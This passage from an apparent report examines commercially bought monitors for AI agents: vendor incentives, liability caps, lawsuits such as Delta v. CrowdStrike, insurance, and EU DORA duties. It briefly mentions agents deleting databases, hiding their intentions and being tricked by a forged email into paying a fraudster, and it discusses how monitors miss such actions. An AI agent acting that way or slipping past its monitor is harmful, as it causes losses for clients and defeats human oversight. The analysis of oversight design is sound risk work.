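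In January 2026, two months after publishing these rules, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors, set up a separate product team, and reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo took the first of these seats.

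These measures address some of the risks. The ban on payment by outcome stops an AI company from buying a good result directly, but Apollo still wants the next contract when it is paid a flat fee. A separate product team makes it harder for knowledge of a competitor's weaknesses to reach Watcher, though Apollo has said that its product draws on its research. The published rules do not specifically address an evaluator that tests its own competitors. This gap matters more as Apollo moves to embedded evaluation, because an evaluator inside an AI company sees much more than one that attacks the company's monitor from outside.

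There is no public evidence that Apollo has distorted a result. It reported weaknesses in both companies' monitors, as an honest evaluator would, but a competitor might do the same. Apollo also displays praise for its research from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of OpenAI's co-founders. The praise may be deserved, but buyers should remember that Apollo evaluates OpenAI.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that safety products are a good idea only where commercial incentives align with safety. Where they don't, commercial pressure pulls a company toward short-term profit. Hobbhahn thinks the two align most clearly in monitoring, because ordinary businesses want protection against leaks and destructive mistakes, and what a vendor learns from these problems should help with more dangerous AI. He acknowledges that this has not yet been confirmed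 in practice.

One commenter objected that a so-called safety monitor might mainly make AI more useful commercially. A reply on Apollo's behalf accepted that good monitors would probably increase productivity, but expected little effect on the most advanced AI. The more practical worry for a customer is that a vendor that follows demand may put little work into protecting against agents that hide their intentions. Few buyers will ask for that protection, though most will notice an agent that deletes a database.

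### Blocking less and charging by the check

A customer notices a false block at once because work stops, but may never notice a harmful call that the monitor missed. In the earlier example, a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor with 92.9% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false blocks and fewer than one miss a day. Nearly all the complaints will be about false blocks, and the vendor can reduce those complaints by raising its threshold for blocking a call.

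Apollo Research advertises that Watcher interrupts "only when it matters". The company cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their organisation's AI code security policies, and argues that people get around security that slows them down. This is a good reason to reduce false blocks, since a monitor that developers have turned off catches nothing. But the same argument could justify setting the threshold for interrupting too high. The customer can detect this only by measuring recall, the share of real problems the monitor catches, as well as counting complaints.

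The way a vendor charges also affects its incentive to check carefully. A vendor that charges a fixed price per check is paid the same for a careful check as for a careless one. Suppose its stronger model reviews 6% of the 100,000 actions a day at 2 cents each, which costs the vendor $120 a day. If it raised its threshold so that only 3% reached the stronger model, it would save about $22,000 a year on this customer without changing the price. The vendor would also earn less if the customer put its agents in a sandbox that left fewer actions to check, so it has little reason to recommend one.

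A flat yearly fee removes the incentive to check more actions than necessary, but the vendor still saves money on every check it skips or simplifies. Charging more for a better model lets the customer pay for quality, but it gives the vendor a reason to exaggerate the danger. *Information security as a credence good* (Ke, Hui and Yue, 2013) describes this risk in managed security, where the provider diagnoses the client's weaknesses and also sells the remedy. The client often lacks the expertise to question the diagnosis.

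Apollo's hosted version of Watcher is free, which avoids these problems but makes it less clear what Apollo gains. Apollo's stated reason is that everyone running agents deserves good security. Free users may also become paying customers, and Hobbhahn mentions access to real-world data as an advantage of selling safety products. Free users can't threaten to stop paying, so they have to rely more on the vendor's concern for its reputation.

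### When the vendor is sold or closes

A vendor's reputation restrains it only if it expects to be around to benefit. Start-up founders who hope to sell their company within two years may care more about signing up customers than about a failure that could come to light in year three. But a buyer that inspects the company carefully will pay less for it if its monitor doesn't work.

Vendors in this market are often bought by larger companies. In Agent Security Index's list of 20 November 2026, Lakera Guard had become Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product had become F5 AI Guardrails. Prompt Security now belongs to SentinelOne and is part of its main platform. A large owner has a bigger reputation to protect and more money to pay for a failure, but it may change the product, its price or the systems it runs on. For example, a customer that chose Prompt Security when it was a small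 specialist may now have to consider SentinelOne's outages too.

Other products stop being maintained. The developers of LLM Guard, a free set of filters for text going into and out of AI models, archived it on 9 July 2026 with a notice that they no longer maintain it. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, but it will gradually become less effective as attackers find new methods. Vigil, another free scanner, last received new code in January 2024.

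The closure of a hosted monitor would be more abrupt, because the verdicts would stop when the vendor switched off its servers. A customer that fails closed would have to stop its agents or find a replacement quickly, while one that fails open could leave them running unchecked until somebody noticed. Outsourced security has long carried this risk, and Schneier on Security's *The Case for Outsourcing Security* mentions managed security companies that went out of business as one reason buyers hesitated to outsource. A customer can prepare with a contract that requires notice of a sale or closure and gives it the right to leave and take its rules and records in a form another monitor can use.

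## Who bears the loss when a bought monitor fails?

Suppose a company holds money for its clients and uses an AI agent to pay it out. A forged email changes the bank details for one payment, the hosted monitor returns "allow", and the agent sends $5 million to a fraudster. The police may never find the fraudster, and the bank may be unable to recall the transfer. The client will claim the money from the company, which will try to recover it from its monitoring vendor and its insurers. Different rules govern each claim, so the company may have to repay the client in full but recover very little from the vendor or insurers.

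### The client's claim against the customer

The client has a contract with the customer, meaning the company that runs the agent, but not with the vendor. If the customer promised to pay out the money only as the client instructed, the client mainly has to show that the money went elsewhere. How carefully the customer chose a monitor usually doesn't matter, because a company that hires someone to help it keep a promise is still bound by the promise. The result is similar if the $5 million was the customer's own money and it owed that sum to a supplier. Paying a fraudster generally doesn't settle the debt, so the customer has to pay the supplier as well.

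A client without such a promise may have to prove that the customer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The customer can respond that it did take care, but in California it can't argue that the agent acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, removes that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The customer can still argue that the agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame. The law also prevents the vendor from defending a wrong verdict by arguing that its model reached it autonomously.

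Outsiders tend to pursue the company they dealt with, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Delta Air Lines' computers, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that Delta must face a proposed class action by passengers who say it unlawfully refused them full refunds (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). The US government also investigated Delta over the disruption but has since closed the probe (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

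### What a vendor's standard terms promise

After repaying the client, the customer will want to recover the $5 million from the vendor. CrowdStrike publishes one set of terms for everything it offers, including agent monitoring. These terms apply unless the customer has negotiated a different agreement, as large companies often do.

Under these terms, the customer would first have trouble showing that the vendor broke a promise at all. CrowdStrike doesn't guarantee that it will find every threat, and the customer agrees not to hold it responsible for those it misses. CrowdStrike does promise that its products will work without "Error", but it defines an error as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as its documentation describes. A monitor built on a language model may allow a payment once and block it on the next try. Even if the mistake is reproducible, the vendor may never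 have promised in its documentation that the monitor would catch every fraud.

If the customer proves an error, CrowdStrike can either try to fix it or end the licence and refund the unused period. If half of a $200,000 one-year licence remained, the refund would be $100,000. If CrowdStrike chose to fix the monitor, the customer would get nothing for the stolen money.

A general limit also applies, under which neither side owes the other for lost profits, revenue, data or business opportunities, or for "consequential" damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a breach. If a payment monitor failed and a payment was stolen, the customer would argue that the loss was a direct result of the failure, while the vendor would blame the fraudster and call the loss indirect. Any damages still owed are capped at the total fees for the product over the term of the order.

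Other companies use a shorter period. Zapier's *Enterprise Agreement Cover Letter*, for example, sets the cap at the fees paid in the 12 months before the claim. Zapier sells automation software, not agent monitoring, but its formula is a useful comparison. The table shows the most a customer paying $200,000 a year could recover of the $5 million.

| Cap | Most the vendor would owe | Share of the loss |
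|---|---|---|
| Fees paid in the last 12 months, when the customer pays monthly and the loss comes after three months | $50,000 | 1% |
| One year's fees | $200,000 | 4% |
| All the fees for a three-year order | $600,000 | 12% |
| Ten times the yearly fee, if the customer can negotiate it | $2 million | 40% |

With a cap of one year's fees, the customer would bear at least $4.8 million before any insurance. Proving claims such as gross negligence can also cost the customer hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, according to lawyers' estimates reported by TechTarget. A customer that expected to recover at most $200,000 would usually have no reason to sue.

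CrowdStrike exempts intellectual property claims and fees the customer owes from its liability limits. Zapier also puts no cap on its promise to cover certain intellectual property claims. But CrowdStrike's main liability clause has no exception for leaks of customer data or for gross negligence. The clause applies only as far as the law allows, so a court might still refuse to enforce part of it.

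A separate clause excuses either side for failures beyond its control that reasonable care could not have prevented, including internet and network outages. If a monitor depends on another company's cloud or AI model and that supplier goes down, the vendor could argue that the clause excuses it, and the customer could reply that a careful vendor would have arranged a backup.

A customer may accept terms like these before a lawyer has read them. Zenity treats logging in or running a free trial as acceptance, and requires anyone who accepts for a company to have the authority to do so. Apollo Research also lets an authorised employee accept its terms for an employer. A team that tries a monitor on live agents could therefore decide who bears a large loss just by signing up. The customer's bill can also grow while the vendor's liability stays capped. Prompt Security's *Terms of Use* let the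 vendor charge extra when a customer exceeds the usage it paid for, which could happen if an agent got stuck in a loop.

Some vendors offer separate protection. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that customers of Falcon Complete, its managed service, get a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach. CrowdStrike has insured itself against claims under the warranty, and reports no material costs from this or its other warranties and indemnities. That may be because the service rarely fails, or because the warranty's conditions exclude most failures. Customers should check whether such a warranty covers money that an agent wrongly transfers, because one written for break-ins may cover only costs such as investigating the breach and notifying people.

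### Delta's attempt to get past the cap

Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing whether a customer can recover more than its contract with a security vendor allows. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged that CrowdStrike sent out the update without testing it or trying it on a small group first. Delta had left automatic updates switched off, but the update reached its computers anyway. Delta put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million.

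On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia dismissed parts of Delta's case and allowed others to continue. Delta can try to prove gross negligence, which its complaint describes as failing to take even the slight care that an inattentive person of common sense would take. It can also pursue a computer trespass claim over the update it had not authorised.

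Reports conflict about the fraud claim. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* report that Ellerbe dismissed it. Stempel reports that a narrower version survived, about CrowdStrike's promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. The passages that CRN quotes fit Stempel's account better, because they show that Ellerbe rejected the claim over statements made before the contract of 30 June 2022. A claim about the promise in the contract itself could therefore have survived. Delta had already withdrawn its claims that the product was defective and that CrowdStrike had broken Georgia's consumer protection law.

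The judge ruled on Delta's allegations without deciding whether they were true. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail. According to CrowdStrike's filing for the quarter ending in April 2026, the case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

The cap is still in dispute. Michael Carlinsky, CrowdStrike's lawyer, expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions". Even $9 million would be under 2% of what Delta says it lost. Transportation Today infers from the ruling that the cap will probably hold, but Ellerbe has not decided whether it does.

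CrowdStrike also relies on the economic loss rule, which stops a company from suing for negligence to recover purely financial losses that its contract already governs. Ellerbe found Delta's general arguments against the rule unpersuasive. Ellerbe considered Delta and CrowdStrike sophisticated businesses that could have agreed to set the rule aside.

Gross negligence matters because courts are reluctant to let a company excuse its own extreme carelessness in advance. Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that do so. California law, which governs CrowdStrike's standard terms, also limits them. The California Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that an advance release from liability for gross negligence is generally unenforceable. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for deliberate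 injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

Missing a single fraud would rarely come close to gross negligence. Even a good monitor misses some harmful actions, and a vendor that publishes its recall has in effect disclosed this to its customers. A customer's case would be more like Delta's if the vendor had sent every customer an untested update that made the monitor allow every action. A computer trespass claim would be harder to make over a hosted monitor, because the vendor changes software on its own servers. Such a claim could apply if the vendor forced a change onto a program on the customer's machines.

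The dispute would also cover the customer's own conduct. CrowdStrike has argued that Delta turned down its help and took far longer than other airlines to recover, NBC Philadelphia reports. A monitoring vendor could similarly ask why the customer let an agent send $5 million without a second approval.

The litigation has been costly for CrowdStrike even though no court has ordered it to pay Delta anything. In the three months to April 2026, CrowdStrike recorded $18.1 million in expenses related to the outage, after insurance, which is more than Carlinsky expects Delta to recover in total. It has also offered settlements to certain customers, but it describes the amounts as immaterial and expects its insurance to cover all of them.

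### Disputes over what the vendor agreed to do

Clorox, the maker of cleaning products, is suing its IT provider Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack. Cognizant ran the help desk that reset Clorox employees' passwords. Clorox's lawsuit includes transcripts of calls in which a hacker allegedly asked for new passwords and help desk staff supplied them without checking who was calling (Carrier Management, 2025).

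TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims by Clorox: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million suit continue. As in Delta's case, the judge has not decided whether the allegations are true.

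Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow help desk service and that it performed this service reasonably. In a statement to CRN, reported in *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant blamed Clorox's "inept" security and said it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

A monitoring vendor could make the same argument about an action it never saw. Some of the harmful actions that Claude Code's auto mode missed in testing never reached its AI model. If the fraudulent payment bypassed the vendor's monitor in the same way, the customer would have trouble blaming the vendor unless the contract required the vendor to cover it. The contract should therefore list the types of action that the monitor judges and specify who must ensure that they reach it.

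Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, made a related complaint when it sued the security company Trustwave in Nevada in December 2015. Affinity had hired Trustwave to investigate a theft of customers' card details. It alleged that Trustwave examined only a small part of Affinity's systems and wrongly reported that it had contained the breach, and that another firm later found the intruders still had access. These are allegations, so the case is better evidence of how a customer might frame such a claim than of whether it would win.

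The Clorox and Affinity disputes depend heavily on records of what the provider did. A customer suing over an AI monitor would need records of the exact request its software sent, the monitor's verdict, and the settings at the time. The customer should keep its own copies, because the vendor may delete records on a schedule or have a stake in how they are interpreted. Regular test results would also help, since a sudden fall in recall could show when a bad update arrived. But CrowdStrike's terms forbid stress tests and publishing performance data, although they allow a customer to compare products for its own use.

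### Can the client sue the vendor directly?

The client never agreed to the vendor's liability cap, so a direct claim could in principle be worth the full $5 million. But the client can't rely on the vendor's promises to the customer. CrowdStrike's terms give no rights to third parties. The client would need to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, and the economic loss rule could again bar the claim because the client lost only money.

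After the 2013 theft of card data from Target, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued both Target and Trustwave in March 2014, accusing Trustwave of failing to protect the retailer's systems. Trustwave replied that it had not monitored Target's network, and both banks dropped their suit within days. Other banks pursued claims against Target alone. A judge allowed their negligence claim to proceed, and Target settled in 2015 for about $39 million.

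Passengers whose flights were disrupted by the CrowdStrike outage also sued the company and lost. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision on 20 May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* explains that a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims, as it would have if they had sued the airlines. The judge reasoned that making vendors liable to passengers would affect the service vendors sell to airlines and probably its price. Because the decision rests on airline law, it gives vendors little protection in other industries.

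A March 2026 ruling is more encouraging for outsiders. It concerns Movate, an outsourcing company accused of contributing to a breach at PowerSchool, whose software schools use to keep student records. The breach exposed the personal information of nearly 50 million people. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that a federal judge let students and teachers pursue claims against Movate, including negligence and negligent supervision. The judge ruled only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to proceed, but the decision shows that a supplier can face claims from people it never dealt with.

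The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some outsiders to claim compensation, because a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid this liability. EU countries must apply their national versions of the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

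The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. If a defective monitor let an agent delete someone's family photos, that person might have a claim against the monitor's maker. The directive doesn't cover the $5 million payment because the loss is purely financial, and it wouldn't even if the money belonged to an individual. Between businesses, who pays still depends on the contract and national law.

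Even with a legal right to claim, an outsider may struggle to show which company was at fault. The agent may run on one company's model and another's platform, while the monitor uses a third company's model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this the "many hands" problem in *Regulating AI Agents*, and argue that rules requiring providers to disclose information don't adequately address it. An injured client's simplest option is often to sue the company it knows, which must then settle responsibility with the others.

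### When the monitor wrongly stops the work

A wrong "block" can also cause a loss. Suppose the monitor refuses a genuine $5 million payment on the last day for completing a purchase, and the client forfeits a $300,000 deposit. The client can claim the deposit from the customer if the customer had promised to pay on time. The customer can then recover at most $200,000 from the vendor under the same cap, which is two-thirds of this smaller loss.

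But the customer may not recover even that. The vendor would probably call the deposit a consequential loss, and CrowdStrike's terms would also exclude the customer's own lost revenue. The customer would also have to explain why nobody approved the payment by hand, because the law generally expects a company to take reasonable steps to limit its losses.

A service credit, which reduces the customer's bill when a service is unavailable for longer than the contract allows, is unlikely to help much. Trustwave once offered a credit of one day's charge, which would be $548 on a contract worth $200,000 a year. A credit tied to availability wouldn't apply at all if the monitor answered promptly but gave the wrong verdict. To cover this case, a contract would need a separate target for wrong blocks, measured on a test set that both sides accept.

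Insurance for business interruption may be more useful. Southwest Airlines sought to recover costs from its insurer, Liberty, after a computer failure. In January 2026, a Texas federal court read the policy as covering costs that Southwest would not have incurred without the interruption, including rerouting passengers. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* describes this reading as broad and favourable to policyholders. The same reading would help a customer that spent money working around a faulty monitor, but only if the customer's policy had similar wording and treated the event as an interruption.

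That second condition could be a problem. Many cyber policies start to pay only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and some cap the payout at a lower amount when the failure is at a supplier. If the monitor blocked a single payment by mistake while both it and the agent were running, an insurer could also argue that nothing was interrupted.

### Which insurance would pay for the stolen $5 million?

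General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would probably not pay for stolen money. Crime and cyber policies often cover payments made because of deception, but usually only up to a separate limit far below the policy's overall one. Some also require the fraudster to have deceived an employee, and an insurer could argue that an AI agent isn't an employee, especially if no person saw the forged email.

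Suppose the customer has $5 million of professional liability insurance with a $100,000 deductible, and a crime policy that pays up to $250,000 for deception. Professional liability insurance covers clients' claims over a company's services, so it could pay most of the loss.

| Cover that applies | Vendor pays | Insurers pay | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $0 | $4.8 million |
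| Crime policy only | $200,000 | $250,000 | $4.55 million |
| Professional liability only | $0 to $200,000 | $4.8 to $4.9 million | Up to $100,000 |

In this example, the wording of the customer's professional liability policy matters much more than the vendor's liability cap. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's rights against the vendor, but the cap still applies. The insurer could recover at most $200,000, so it would bear nearly the whole loss.

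Payments from vendors can also lead to disputes with insurers. United Airlines' cyber insurer has argued in federal court that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Before accepting a vendor's settlement, a customer should check how it affects the insurance claim and whether its insurer has to agree.

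Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies would probably not cover the stolen payment anyway, so the exclusions would make little difference to it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that is more threatening, because it is meant for professional liability and similar policies and applies to almost any use of AI. It could remove the cover in the last row of the table, moving up to $4.8 million of the loss back to the customer. A monitor would not solve this problem, since a loss caused by an AI monitor's wrong verdict is also connected with AI.

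Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, insures AI agents and has written a standard for auditing them. These policies are too new to show how insurers will treat a large claim. A customer should ask whether a policy covers money sent to a fraudster and mistakes by the monitor as well as the agent, and whether the cover continues if the vendor changes its model.

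An insurer that sets premiums for agents by testing them would have a reason to care how well the monitor works, because it would pay for losses the monitor failed to prevent, whereas the vendor risks little more than its fees. The insurer would also see claims from many companies and could learn which monitors are linked to fewer losses, as Coalition has tried to do with managed detection and response.

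### Does buying a monitor show that the customer took care?

A bought monitor can help the customer defend against a negligence claim, because courts consider whether a company used the precautions available to it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A client could make the same argument against a company that let agents move money without a monitor.

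Under the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a monitor costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 6% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $250,000 a year (5% of $5 million), so going without it would look careless. If the monitor cut the chance only to 5%, it would prevent an expected loss of just $50,000 a year, and buying it would be poor evidence of care.

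Critics worry that companies will get credit for buying a monitor whether or not it works. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, describes automated oversight as a means of "liability laundering". In this account, a monitoring platform produces a clean report, the company shows it to a regulator as evidence of diligence, and nobody checks whether the report is true. After a failure, responsibility is lost in a chain of automated approvals. The post compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid for the ratings. It adds that a monitor and an agent built on the same model may have the same blind spots.

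This argument is partly persuasive. A customer that wants a certificate more than protection has little reason to look for the monitor's mistakes, as was true of the factories in Gujarat that paid for their own pollution audits. The concern about shared blind spots is also reasonable, though a customer can reduce the risk by choosing a monitor built on a different model.

But the post offers no data on automated monitors. Its conclusion that human review cannot work relies heavily on a case in which a prominent law firm filed documents with false citations written by AI. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports the view that people miss a lot, but the automated monitor caught far more of the same commands, so replacing a tired reviewer with a monitor can be an improvement.

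"Laundering" also exaggerates how much responsibility a customer can pass on. The customer in the example still owes its client $5 million if it broke a contract, and it can recover only 4% of that from the vendor. The charge fits negligence cases better, because there a persuasive record of oversight could leave the client to bear the whole loss even though the monitor failed.

A court can guard against this by asking how the customer used the monitor. Evidence of care would include the customer's own test results, a reason for each important setting, and records showing that staff acted on alerts. A customer would have a much weaker defence if it ignored warnings, as Target did before its 2013 breach, or if it let payments go ahead whenever the monitor failed to respond, only because that was the default setting. A company that buys a monitor should expect the client's lawyers to read the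 monitor's records, which can help the client as much as the customer.

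## What do regulators require of a firm that outsources oversight?

Regulators set duties that apply before there is any loss for a court to allocate. Most regulators start from the same principle, that a firm may hire someone else to do a task but stays responsible for the result.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under its Article 28, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a firm that relies on outside IT services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for its legal obligations. In their June 2023 guidance, the US banking agencies likewise expect a bank to meet the same requirements as if it did the work itself. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles in December 2025 that make a bank's board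 ultimately responsible for overseeing its suppliers. So if an agent sends a client's money to a fraudster, the supervisor will hold the bank responsible even if a vendor's monitor approved the payment.

DORA also sets detailed rules for how a firm chooses, supervises and leaves a supplier. For example, an EU bank might use agents to pay invoices for its business clients, with a vendor's hosted monitor checking each payment.

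### Does the monitor support a critical function?

The bank first has to classify the service. DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, covers digital and data services that a supplier provides through IT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted monitor fits this description. The definition doesn't mention price, so a free service such as Apollo's hosted version of Watcher would presumably count. A team that signs up for a free service without telling anyone could put the bank in breach of several of the duties below.

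It is less clear whether the monitor supports a "critical or important function", which would trigger the strictest requirements. A function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or if its failure would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence or with financial services law. Paying clients' invoices very probably qualifies at a bank that does a lot of it, but the monitor doesn't make the payments. In EIOPA's *2750*, an answer published by the EU's insurance supervisor, the European Commission says that a service supports a function if the function can't be delivered without it, and that there is no minimum level of use.

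The answer may therefore depend on whether the agents fail closed or fail open when the monitor is down. If they fail closed, no payment goes out without the monitor's verdict, so the monitor is plainly necessary. If they fail open, payments continue during an outage, and the bank could argue that it doesn't need the monitor to deliver them. Accepting that argument would mean lighter rules for the riskier setting. But the argument is weak if the monitor is the bank's main control over its agents, because paying invoices without it could breach the bank's duties to manage risk. The Commission's answer is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A cautious bank would treat the monitor as supporting a critical function under either setting.

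Services that include human analysts, such as someone who reads an agent's logs through the vendor's software, are harder to classify. The European Banking Authority published separate final guidelines for suppliers of non-IT services on 18 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) warns that many services now combine IT and non-IT work, and that firms must judge whether the IT part is enough to bring a service under DORA. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* calls the split unmanageable in practice. Treating the whole service as IT seems safest for now, since DORA already applies and the guidelines had no effective date when they were published.

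### Before the bank signs

DORA requires a bank to check that the vendor is suitable and meets appropriate security standards. The bank must also look for conflicts of interest, such as when a vendor sells both the agent and the monitor.

For a critical function, DORA also requires the bank to consider whether the vendor would be hard to replace, and whether the bank already relies on the same company, or a closely connected one, for other critical services. A bank that builds its agents in Copilot Studio and adds Microsoft's own monitor would be relying on Microsoft for both. DORA allows this, but the bank must weigh the costs and benefits of using another vendor.

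The bank must tell its supervisor about the planned contract and enter it in a register of all its IT suppliers. For critical functions, the implementing rules reproduced in Glama's *DORA ITS register templates* extend the register to subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service. When Watcher Live launched, those subcontractors would probably have included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models judged the agents' actions. If the bank instead ran the software itself and called those models under its own accounts, the two companies would become its direct suppliers, and it would have to bring two more contracts into line with DORA.

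The register also has to stay accurate, which is difficult if the vendor changes models or cloud providers. Long supply chains are normal in banking. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reports an average of four subcontractors per contract in its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). DORA requires a bank to consider whether such a chain would stop it, or its supervisor, from monitoring the outsourced service.

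### What the contract must contain

DORA requires certain terms in every IT contract and additional terms for services that support a critical function. The additional terms matter most for a monitor.

| Subject | Every IT contract | Added for critical functions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Agreed service levels | Precise numerical and qualitative targets |
| Changes | Notice before the vendor moves the service or data to another country or region | Notice of anything that might materially affect performance |
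| Incidents | Help for free or at a price set in advance | Contingency plans that the vendor has tested |
| Inspection | Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Audits by the bank, its chosen auditor or its supervisor, and participation in the bank's simulated attacks |
| Leaving | Rights to terminate and to recover data | A transition period in which the vendor keeps providing the service |

The terms in the right-hand column would give the bank much of what an ordinary customer has to negotiate. CrowdStrike's standard terms, for example, forbid stress tests, so a bank that used CrowdStrike's monitor for a critical function would need a different agreement.

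But DORA doesn't specify what the performance targets should measure. A target of 99.9% availability is precise and numerical, yet a vendor could meet it with a monitor that catches only half of harmful payments. The bank has to ask for the targets it needs, such as at least 90% recall and at most 0.1% false positives on a test set that both sides accept. The choice of targets also affects which changes the vendor must announce. A vendor that has promised only availability could argue that a new AI model makes no difference to the agreed service, which would be much harder to argue if it had promised a level of recall.

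DORA also sets no minimum for the vendor's liability, so a contract can contain every term in the table and still cap what the bank can recover at one year's fees.

These terms may be hard to get. DORA's preamble acknowledges that financial firms often struggle to negotiate suitable terms with IT suppliers, or to enforce audit rights already in their contracts. The bank must have these terms, so if a vendor refuses them, the bank is supposed to find another vendor.

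### Audits, incidents and exit

Under DORA, a bank's contract for any service that supports a critical function must give it the right to inspect the vendor, which an ordinary customer could do only with the vendor's consent. The bank must decide in advance how often to audit and what to examine, and it can share auditors with others. For technically complex services, it must also verify that the auditors have the right skills. An auditor who can check passwords and backups may not know how to test a language model's judgement.

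If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance. This limit on the right to audit could matter a great deal for hosted monitors. A monitoring vendor holds records of many companies' agents, so it could reasonably refuse to open its systems and offer a certificate instead. The bank would do better to ask the vendor to run the bank's own test cases under an auditor's supervision.

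Under the time limits described by the European Supervisory Authorities, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of concluding that an incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank notices at 10 a.m. that the monitor is approving everything, and concludes at noon that this is a major incident, it must notify its supervisor by 4 p.m. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one within a month after the fuller report. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also inform them without undue delay. The bank may hire a company to file the reports but remains responsible for them.

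All these deadlines depend on the bank noticing the fault. If nobody plants test actions or counts how many actions the monitor blocks, the monitor could approve everything for weeks without the bank reporting it.

The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the vendor, with an alternative supplier or a way to do the work itself. The plan must cover a vendor that goes bankrupt and one whose service gets worse. A bank that doesn't measure recall would have trouble knowing when the service had worsened.

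### Direct supervision of the largest suppliers

DORA also lets EU supervisors examine the most important suppliers themselves. They published the first list of these suppliers on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the supervisors used financial firms' registers to assess how much the sector relied on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. The supervisors will now check whether the designated companies manage their risks properly, and can inspect them and make recommendations. If a company doesn't follow the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using its service.

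Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the November 2025 list, nor is any company that specialises in monitoring agents. Supervisors would therefore reach most monitors only through the cloud providers that host them. Microsoft, which offers a monitor, is on the list, but an examination of its risk management is unlikely to measure how many harmful tool calls the monitor misses. Supervisors' control over the big American companies is also in doubt. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that control over cloud providers could still be limited.

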